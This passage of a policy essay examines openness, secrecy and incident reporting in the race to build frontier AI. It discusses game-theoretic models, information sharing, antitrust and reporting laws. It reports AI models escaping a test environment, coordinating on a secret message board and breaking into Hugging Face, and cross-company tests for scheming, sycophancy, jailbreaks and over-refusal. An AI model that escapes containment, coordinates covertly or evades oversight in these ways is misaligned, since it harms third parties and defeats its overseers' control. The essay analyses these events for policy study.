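- **Accepting a handicap.** If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a long lead can afford the safe one.

Having more capable developers also makes it more likely that one of them will go ahead without safeguards. Suppose each developer independently has a 90% chance of holding back. The chance that all of them hold back is 73% with three developers, but only 12% with twenty.

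Openness makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, which Bostrom notes was one of OpenAI's stated reasons for existing. Some people also hope that many AIs of similar strength would keep one another in check. Bostrom doubts they would, partly because developers who build on the same published code may all copy the same flaw. He preferred partial openness, which would let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals without giving them access to everything else.

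### Safer methods and bolder use

People may use a technology more boldly when it becomes safer, which complicates the case for sharing safety methods, even though that case looks the easiest to make. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper on races between states, calls this risk compensation. In its model, two states compete to deploy a new technology, and one starts ahead. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or wait until it knows more. A state with enough knowledge can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Stronger versions are more likely to win the race, but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both sides. States gain knowledge at random, and a state that fully masters the technology can deploy it without danger.

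In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, so losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster. The states change their behaviour when the risk of deploying the most powerful version passes about 17% and again at about 20%. The model's formulas give the following results for a race that begins with one state ahead:

| Chance of disaster each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
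|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait; if they draw level, both deploy a weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys a weaker version and the laggard waits; if they draw level, both deploy the most powerful one | 9% |
| 16% | Both always deploy the most powerful version they have | 17% |
| 5% | The same | 5% |

An improvement that cuts the risk of each deployment from 22% to 16% therefore makes a disaster about four times as likely. Once the risk is below 17%, further cuts reduce the danger, but even at 5% the race is slightly more dangerous than it was at 22%. These figures are optimistic because, where the model allows several equilibria, they assume the states settle on the safest one.

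In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, this reversal occurs only among competitors that are not yet deploying their riskiest technology. The more hostile states are, the higher the level of risk at which they start deploying it, so a safety improvement increases their risk-taking less. Sharing a safety method may therefore do the most good when the recipient is a bitter rival already taking the greatest risks, though governments are probably least willing to help such a rival.

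The sudden jumps in the table come from a model with only three levels of knowledge, and no real government could tell a 22% risk from a 16% one. But governments and companies respond to how safe they believe a technology to be. Exaggerated claims for a shared safety method are therefore especially dangerous, because they could encourage bolder use without reducing the risk. Developers could reduce this danger by sharing evidence of where the method fails along with the method itself.

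### Why large prizes encourage secrecy

Even where sharing would help everyone, a company may prefer to keep a discovery to itself. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) studies two firms racing to finish a product, such as a vaccine. Each can work with existing technology or look for a faster method. A firm that finds the faster method can patent it and charge its rival for a licence, or keep it secret.

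A company that patents a faster method can earn a licence fee, but its rival also learns that it has lost the search for that method. The rival may then do best to stop searching and finish the product with existing technology. This gives it a better alternative to buying a licence, so it will pay less for one. If the discoverer keeps the method secret, the rival may waste months looking for it.

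A firm benefits from concealing a faster method when the prize for finishing is large and the law strongly protects firms that made the same discovery earlier or independently but didn't patent it. Suppose a firm needs a year on average to finish with existing technology, while finding the faster method takes half a year and finishing with it takes another fifth of a year. If an independent discoverer can always keep using the method after a rival patents it, firms reliably disclose only when the prize is less than 5.8 times the expected cost of finishing with existing technology. If the discoverer's legal challenge succeeds no more than 75% of the time, firms disclose however large the prize is.

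With these numbers, a race lasts 5.1 months on average if both firms conceal their discoveries and 4.2 months if they share them. Kim and Poggi regard the slower pace as a loss, which makes sense for vaccines. The delay could be welcome for a dangerous technology, but firms would spend it duplicating research rather than working on safety, and neither would know how close the other was to finishing.

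If frontier developers respond in the same way, they will share least when leading in AI seems most valuable. A developer that can't patent a training method has even less reason to publish it, because rivals could then use it without paying. Bostrom's recruitment motive encourages publishing, but it may not be enough once a single method is worth billions.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader might share more willingly if it got something in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that the leader pass on some of its discoveries if the laggard gives up a dangerous line of work. They named this bargain after the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they aren't building bombs.

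Their model, also in a preliminary paper, has two states, a leader and a laggard, whose researchers make useful discoveries at random. Any new discovery by the leader might be a breakthrough that gives it a lasting advantage. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states. Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader gets any breakthrough for itself, while the laggard gets a steady supply of technology that the leader has already tested. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on.

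In their main example, a state loses 1 for each period of research, which has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. Each discovery yields 0.9 per period. The leader keeps all of this until the laggard has the discovery too, and then they split it. Each new discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. The winner then receives 1 in every later period, and the loser loses 4. Without a deal, even a hopeless laggard would keep researching, because a period of research brings it future benefits worth 3.4 on average and a loss of only 1.25, including the harm from its own accidents.

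Working through the formulas shows when each side prefers to keep the deal:

| Gap, in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning if both race | Leader's gain from keeping the deal | Laggard's gain from keeping the deal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 3.3 | −4.1 | The laggard races |
| 2 | 24% | 0.8 | 2.2 | The deal holds |
| 3 | 17% | −0.5 | 5.8 | The leader stops sharing |

The leader avoids losing 9 over all future periods by withholding one discovery. It loses 12.3 in the race that follows if the gap is 1, but only 8.5 if the gap is 3, because a distant laggard is less of a threat. The laggard, by contrast, would rather race when it is close behind. Sharing therefore requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

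Higher stakes can make the bargain easier to reach because the leader is more afraid of losing. If the loser's penalty is only 1 per period instead of 4, the leader won't share at any gap. If the penalty is 9, the bargain works at a gap of 3 but no longer at 2, because the laggard also has more to gain from racing.

Paying a laggard to stay out of the race often fails where sharing discoveries with it works. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that expects this won't stop in the first place. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats.

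The bargain doesn't always need good monitoring either. Stafford and Trager tested versions in which the laggard can do research in secret or the leader can hide its discoveries. Both versions hold under some conditions, for example when the breakthrough is probably far off. But they expect real agreements to need some way of detecting cheating on a large scale.

### The nuclear precedent

In the early 1960s President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed states could grow greatly within a decade. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. Stafford and Trager partly credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the UN General Assembly approved in 1968. The first American and Soviet drafts banned the spread of weapons but offered nothing in return. States without nuclear weapons, several of which could have built a bomb within years, refused to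 give up that option on those terms. The superpowers then added a promise to share peaceful nuclear technology.

Historians and political scientists disagree about how much the promise mattered. Dane Swango argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that renounced the bomb, and it shared nuclear technology with some countries outside the treaty. Some studies find that states that received civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons, though one of them also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers made their help conditional on recipients joining non-proliferation agreements, and Rebecca Davis Gibbons finds that this persuaded some states to join. The case therefore supports conditional help more clearly than unconditional help.

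Such a bargain would be harder with AI. A reactor and a bomb use related science, but inspectors can look for the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Bostrom notes that basic AI research usually produces general methods with many uses, so a discovery shared for medicine might also speed up the research that the laggard had promised to stop. Under one arrangement that Stafford and Trager suggest, the leader would hand over everything it discovered before a certain date, which would at least limit this problem to older work.

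The laggard also has to let the leader reach the breakthrough first. A commercial competitor might accept that if the offer were good enough, but between China and the United States, whichever was behind would have to believe that it could tolerate the other's victory. The model also has only two players, and with several rivals at different distances from the leader, one offer might not suit them all.

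### Three proposals for wider sharing

Recent proposals would share much more than the nuclear powers did, but they differ in what they share and who receives it:

| Proposal | What developers share | Who receives it | Expected effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, algorithms, experiments and training runs, but not the trained models' parameters | Everyone | Less reason to look for better algorithms, while governments limit the pace directly |
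| Internal model transparency | Use of any model that a developer's own staff use | Researchers at rival laboratories | Possibly faster at first, then slower |
| Open model weights | The trained model itself | Anyone who downloads it | Faster spread of AI and more competitors near the frontier |

Total research transparency is central to AI 2040, the AI Futures Project's proposal for managing the arrival of superintelligence. The United States and China would agree to regulate frontier AI together, and each country's research would be visible to the other and to everyone else. Members of the public could pay to run experiments on frontier models inside secure data centres, but nobody could view or copy the models' parameters.

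Publishing the algorithms would remove most of the advantage a company gets from inventing better ones. For example, many researchers want AI models to keep reasoning in readable text so that people can check it. Today, a company might abandon this safeguard for fear that a competitor will do so first. Under the plan, it could see that no competitor was trying to abandon the safeguard, and if it tried to do so itself, it would have to share the results with all of them.

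The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose writer works at METR, says full transparency would help people who assess AI risks. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR had to prepare specific questions and show how each related to the danger of models acting against their developers' wishes. It couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail and then follow up on anything surprising. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. With full transparency, outsiders could find problems they hadn't thought to ask about, and researchers at competing companies would have the expertise and the motive to report a breach.

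The writer also calls the proposal "a very tall order", because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The writer thinks outside auditing, a narrower substitute, is more likely. The AI Futures Project itself worries that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them if they had to publish the results, and that secret projects could use the published algorithms. Its very rough guess is that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under its plan, compared with 14% if researchers worked in sealed data centres and couldn't leave. It accepts the leaks because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects.

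Internal model transparency is a much less demanding proposal. Once a laboratory's staff begin using a new model, researchers at rival laboratories must be allowed to use it too. The proposal is aimed at AI that helps to build better AI. If Anthropic had the best programming model, Google DeepMind could combine it with its own strengths, such as better scientific data. Each laboratory would then have less reason to spend heavily on automating AI research, because its rivals would share the benefit. The rivals' safety teams might also notice problems that the developer had missed.

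The proposal's author concedes that it would probably speed up AI at first, because companies that had fallen behind could rejoin the race. A larger group of serious competitors would also find it harder to agree on a slowdown. Laboratories would still want better programming models, since customers pay well for them. A government would have to check that rivals got the same model as the developer's own staff, at a reasonable price. A law covering only American companies might slow the race between them, but Chinese laboratories could keep automating their research.

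When a developer releases a model's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, anyone with enough computing power can run the model and retrain it. Users don't necessarily learn how the developer trained it, but they can build on it and remove many of its safeguards. Bostrom's argument about source code also applies to weights. Releasing them brings more developers near the frontier, which makes it harder for the leading developer to pause but also harder for a small group to control the technology.

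The deal that Stafford and Trager describe works because the leader can stop sharing if the laggard cheats. Open weights don't give the leader this leverage, because a developer can't take back a model that others have downloaded. Access to an internal model is easier to use this way, since its owner can cut off a rival at any time. Anthropic, for example, ended OpenAI's access to its models in August 2025. A law requiring laboratories to serve every rival would remove this threat unless it let them exclude those that broke an agreement.

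Both transparency schemes are still only proposals, so the ratings below depend mostly on models, analogies and argument:

| What developers disclose | Who gains most | Likely effect on race pressure | Misuse risk | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research and source code | Developers that are behind | Smaller prize but a closer race; could go either way | Moderate | Weak: plausible argument, no direct test |
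| Safety methods | Everyone, if the improvement is large | Probably lower; small improvements may invite bolder use | Low | Weak: one model of risk compensation |
| Goals and plans | Rivals and the public | Probably lower, if others can check them | Low | Weak: argument only |
| Older discoveries, in return for restraint | The leader and the laggard | Lower if the gap is in the right range | Moderate | Modest: one model and a disputed nuclear precedent |
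| Nearly all research, as in AI 2040 | Outside researchers and developers that are behind | Lower under a working US–China deal; higher if secret projects benefit | Moderate to high | Weak: untested |
| Internal models, to rivals only | Laboratories that are behind | Possibly higher at first, lower later | Moderate, because more people have access | Weak: untested |
| Open model weights | Users and smaller developers | Probably higher near the frontier | High for dangerous models, and irreversible | Weak on race effects: mostly inferred from open source code |

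## Reporting safety practices and incidents

A developer can publish its safety rules, test results and accounts of its accidents without revealing how it builds its models. Rivals who see it taking care have less reason to assume they must cut corners to keep up. An accident report also alerts other companies to a danger that their own models may share, so they expect to gain less by racing alone. Customers, insurers and regulators can penalise a company for taking shortcuts only if they find out about them.

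Like a promise to slow down, a safety report does little for trust if a careless company could publish the same one. Suppose an observer sees a 40% chance that a developer is careful, and the developer then publishes its failure rates on a fixed set of tests, which 70% of careful companies but only 20% of careless ones would be willing to do. By the formula used earlier for costly signals, the estimate rises to

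0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 70%.

If companies can choose which tests to report, careless companies will leave out the tests they failed. If 60% of careless companies then publish results, the estimate reaches only 44%.

Reporting an accident can also be expensive. A company that discovers one before anyone else can report it or try to hide it. If reporting costs $10 million in lost business and being exposed costs $30 million, the company does better by hiding any accident that has less than a one-in-three chance of coming to light. A $10 million fine for the accident itself, whether the company reports it or is exposed, would raise that threshold to one in two, while a fine for concealment would lower it.

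American aviation addresses this problem by protecting pilots who report incidents. Since 1976, pilots have sent reports of near misses to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator waives penalties for most unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days.

### What competitors tell each other

AI companies have a channel of their own in the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

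- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data,
- threats, such as groups trying to steal or manipulate a model, and how they go about it,
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons, hack computers or act on its own.

Only the last of these reveals much about the race, because a company that warns others that its new model can help to build a weapon also reveals how capable the model is. The agreement therefore restricts what recipients may do with a warning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including better safeguards, safety tests and plans for handling incidents. But if a warning shows that a rival is ahead, recipients will still know that, whatever the restrictions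 on its use.

The same document argues that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors, or if telling the Forum about a problem obliges them to tell a regulator. It recommends mandatory reporting for serious, precisely defined incidents and voluntary channels for near misses. The Forum's members have an interest in this argument because they would have to obey any stricter rules, but the aviation system is based on the same reasoning.

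In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The announcement doesn't include the number of warnings or an example of a fault that a company fixed because of one, so outsiders have to rely on the Forum's own account of its success. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had already noted that few details of the sharing mechanism were public.

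The Forum hopes to include other frontier developers, but xAI and all the Chinese developers are currently outside it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use it against Chinese competitors by sharing information about attempts to copy their models through distillation (training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one), according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. This may accustom American rivals to working together, but it gives a Chinese developer no reason to expect restraint from them. The agreement also doesn't cover whether a member has slowed down, which was the most important information in the stag hunt.

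### Testing a competitor's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which were already on the market. Each company switched off some of the filters that normally surround its models so that the filters wouldn't interfere with the tests.

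*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic did most of its testing. An AI agent based on Claude played users in invented situations, some extreme, and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging. The average scores come from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. OpenAI mostly used its standard tests, including one in which a user tries to trick a model into revealing a password.

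Both companies published their findings on 27 August 2025:

| Behaviour | Tester | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped, sometimes with plans for attacks; o3 and Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
| Flattering users or agreeing with their delusions | Anthropic | Every model except o3 had some trouble with this |
| Refusing harmless requests | Anthropic | o3 did so in about 4% of the extreme scenarios, Sonnet 4 in less than 1% |
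| Obeying the developer's instructions over the user's | OpenAI | The Claude models did as well as o3 or slightly better |
| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Making things up | OpenAI | The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more but made more things up |
| Scheming against users or developers | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

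Neither company claimed that the comparison was exact. Anthropic couldn't see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, and its scores depended heavily on which situations it chose to test. Its report also isn't entirely consistent about o4-mini. The summary says that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but a later passage groups o4-mini with the models that cooperated more with misuse.

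Anthropic and OpenAI's tests of each other's models were better evidence of good faith than a published safety framework would have been. Each company let a rival look for embarrassing faults. Anthropic also publicly reported that two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were overall at least as well behaved as its own, which a company would not say to win customers. The companies exchanged results before publishing to avoid misunderstandings. This gave each a chance to object, but both reports still contain unflattering findings about both companies. OpenAI (2025) reported that the tests were easy to run and that common tools would make them easier still.

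But neither company risked much, because customers could already use and test all of these models. The exercise revealed nothing about unreleased models, security or the pace of development.

### The antitrust obstacle

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that companies may have limited the exercise to released models for legal reasons. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition.

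Joint safety tests and warnings about jailbreaks would probably pass that second test. An agreement to pause is much riskier. If several laboratories agree to stop developing a kind of model once one of them finds a dangerous ability, a court could treat this as competitors restricting output, a classic offence under the Act. Felstead finds a similar problem with OpenAI's promise in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-minded project that is close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. Even companies that expect to win in court may avoid the risk, because private plaintiffs in antitrust cases can claim three times their losses.

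Felstead discusses four remedies:

| Remedy | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Guarantee the rule of reason and limit damages to actual losses | The law excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to add an exception for safety pauses |
| Copy the exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Let companies exchange warnings about AI risks without breaking antitrust law | It would cover information but not pauses |
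| Issue new guidelines | Tell companies what the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) will accept | Guidelines don't bind courts or private plaintiffs |
| Request a "business review" | Get the Justice Department's opinion on a particular plan | Companies have to do this for each plan |

The two agencies withdrew their old guidelines in December 2024 and were working on new ones by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). September's calls for a slowdown made the question more urgent, but officials were wary of an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies could use it to keep others out. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust work, thought existing law left room for safety cooperation and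 offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects these statements.

Congress has considered a narrow exemption, proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data from their models. The proposal became part of the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't need a waiver. The defence bill had stalled in the Senate. The House version would also renew the 2015 cybersecurity law, which Congress had extended only until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law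 Extension*. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) included an unresolved debate over whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

Antitrust law therefore obstructs some kinds of openness much more than others. Companies can exchange warnings about an attack fairly safely. The legal risk grows when they discuss release dates, training budgets or the pace of development, which they would need to do to slow down together. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that safe harbours only partly protect agreements to slow down. A lawsuit has already accused leading developers of conspiring to slow progress, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). A company can still slow down on its own and say so in public. It can also give a government whatever a statute requires, because obeying a statute isn't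 an agreement with a competitor.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned off. The models escaped the environment that was supposed to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model.

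The victim spoke first. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report. OpenAI discovered its own part when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The public then learned the rest in stages:

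| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Someone had broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its models were responsible, and it had intentionally left safeguards off |
| 27 July | Hugging Face | A technical timeline of the attack |
| 5 August | OpenAI, at the Black Hat security conference | The agents had coordinated on a secret message board |
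| 26 August | OpenAI | A 37-page technical report |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | A 91-page analysis of how the agents behaved |

OpenAI admitted responsibility within days of discovering it. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, so silence would have been risky. The case is weak evidence that a company would report an accident that nobody else could see.

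The earlier warnings took longer to become public. The behaviour behind the attack had appeared in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months before the break-in, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) explains that OpenAI admitted in its own report that it had missed or failed to act on several signs of models breaking out of their test environments. If competitors had heard about these near misses in May, they could have checked their own test environments before anyone outside was harmed.

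On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The earliest incident happened in April, so the public learned of it at least three months later. OpenAI's example may have prompted Anthropic's disclosure, but the dates alone aren't enough to establish that.

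### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control, to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it.

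OpenAI chose the period that the independent investigation covered. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July, while the web version (Redwood Research, 2026) gives a starting date of 26 June. Either way, the investigation left out May, when the behaviour first appeared. Readers therefore have an independent account of what the agents did during the attack, but only OpenAI's account of the months when it could have prevented the attack.

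METR has since said that a full investigation would need to establish which models took part, which safeguards were active and whether the agents deceived people. Investigators would also need to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the company's remedies would remove the cause. This could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, although a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner. A commenter on the discussion page for *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes. The board doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate. Airlines also have less reason to resist, because plaintiffs can't use the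 board's conclusions as evidence in suits for damages.

In its technical report, OpenAI promised tighter limits on what its research systems can reach, regular automated security tests, monitoring of its models' chains of thought, changes to training and a central team for handling incidents. It also concluded that the safeguards already used in its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. OpenAI had therefore protected its customers better than its research environment, and other developers could check their own systems for the same fault.

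The incident also affected the wider debate. OpenAI's summer pause in training followed it, and Amodei cited it in September when he called for a slower pace. On the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill for testing frontier models and reporting incidents voluntarily. He had presumably drafted it before the admission, which nonetheless strengthened the case for such bills.

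### What governments should tell each other

A government that receives a report of an AI accident has to decide which other governments should see it. Several countries have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The British and American institutes know the most because the leading companies are willing to work with them. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a scheme for deciding what these two should pass on to institutes in other countries.

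The first question is whether sharing would build trust, help other institutes do their work or bring their views on risk closer together. If it would, the institute asks two more questions:

- Could the information include a company's commercial secrets?
- If it leaked, could it help someone to build more capable AI or threaten national security?

If the answer to both questions is no, the institute shares the information by default. If either answer is yes, the information shouldn't go to the whole network, though the institute might still give it to a trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, the institute decides case by case.

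Suppose that OpenAI had given the American institute a detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in. Sharing it would help other institutes prepare for similar attacks. But the report would describe OpenAI's internal systems and their weaknesses, and a thief could use a leaked copy to steal a model, so the full report would stay out of the network. Thurnherr puts detailed reports of cyber incidents at frontier companies in the most restricted group, and suggests that institutes might share less detailed versions. The American institute could warn others with a summary stating that agents had escaped from a test, how long this went unnoticed and which kinds of monitoring failed.

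Thurnherr gives a practical reason for this caution, which is that companies cooperating voluntarily may stop sharing secrets with an institute that leaks them. But the caution also means that governments without frontier companies of their own learn less about the common danger. Institutes can still freely share a definition of an "AI incident", which they need to compare their reports. This scheme is for partners, and the United States and China have agreed on a separate channel for AI incidents.

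### Duties to governments and the public

Laws can require companies to report information they would rather hide. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine them was due to begin in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

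| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework | Summaries of their safety documents where needed |
| What they report privately | Critical safety incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | Safety incidents | Serious incidents, and a safety report on each model |
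| Who receives the reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Penalty for false statements | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading answers to the Commission |

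Illinois's SB 315 is the first state measure to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). An auditor could notice that a company isn't following its published framework. Neither California nor New York requires an outside party to check this.

Congress might replace all three state laws, and a weak federal law could undo their stronger parts, such as the audits in Illinois. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent verification. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who supports the act, hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

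The maximum fines can affect whether developers report incidents or hide them. If regulators discover one concealed incident in five, a developer that hides an incident in California can expect a fine of at most $200,000 on average, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions. With annual sales of €20 billion, the same developer could face a European fine of €600 million, or €120 million on average at the same rate of discovery. In the United States, most of the incentive to report probably has to come from fear of lawsuits and lost customers.

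How the laws define an incident may matter more than the fines. California's law covers deaths and injuries that follow from stolen models or loss of control, and harm from catastrophes. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test meant to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face killed no one, so OpenAI's duty to report it would have depended on that last category, and lawyers could argue either way about whether it applied. The European rules apply to models on the EU market, but the model mainly responsible was an unreleased research model. OpenAI publicly admitted the break-in well within California's 15-day deadline, but the 15 days start only when a company discovers an incident, so a developer that doesn't look closely at its own tests will have little to report.

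These reports will also reach rivals slowly. California exempts them from its public records law, and the emergency office publishes only anonymous summaries, once a year from 2027. The secrecy protects companies' security and makes it less risky for them to be candid. But a competitor deciding whether to slow down next month can't use a summary of last year's incidents, especially one that doesn't name the companies.

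### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a team led from Stanford University, measures openness more directly. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about its data, computing power, models, safety tests and how people use its products. Companies can submit their own answers, and the researchers look for public information on those that don't.

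| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 |

In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. The companies closest to the frontier did much worse. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31 and xAI 14.

Part of the fall since 2024 comes from harder questions and a change in which companies were assessed. But Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM rose from 64 to 95 on the same new questions, so harder questions can't be the whole explanation. The pattern fits the idea that racing promotes secrecy, but it also fits the simpler explanation that IBM and Writer sell mainly to businesses that ask for this information before they buy.

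A company can score high on the index without being careful. It gets credit for disclosing a test result, good or bad, and many of the index's questions have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Publishing details about data and computing power could even help rivals catch up.

### Whether disclosure changes behaviour

Being scored seems to make companies disclose more. For the 2024 edition, developers released new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 questions. The best evidence on whether disclosure also makes companies more careful comes from other industries.

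American mining provides the closest thing to a clean test of safety disclosure. A 2010 law required publicly traded mine owners to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the same records were already public elsewhere. Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared these owners' mines with those of other owners. Injuries fell by 13% and safety citations by 11%, while output per worker fell by about 0.9%. Disclosure probably had these effects because it brought the records to the attention of investors who had never looked for them.

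An AI developer that has to publish its failures could choose easier tests, or stop looking for dangerous abilities that it would have to report. Doctors responded in a similar way when New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite, 2003) found that they operated on healthier patients, and that sicker patients ended up worse off.

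Mines and hospitals report deaths and injuries, which inspectors can count. An AI company's most important risks are accidents that haven't happened yet, so its reports depend much more on its own judgement. A mine with a bad safety record faces higher costs, whereas some investors may take news that a model can hack its way out of a test as a sign that its developer is ahead.

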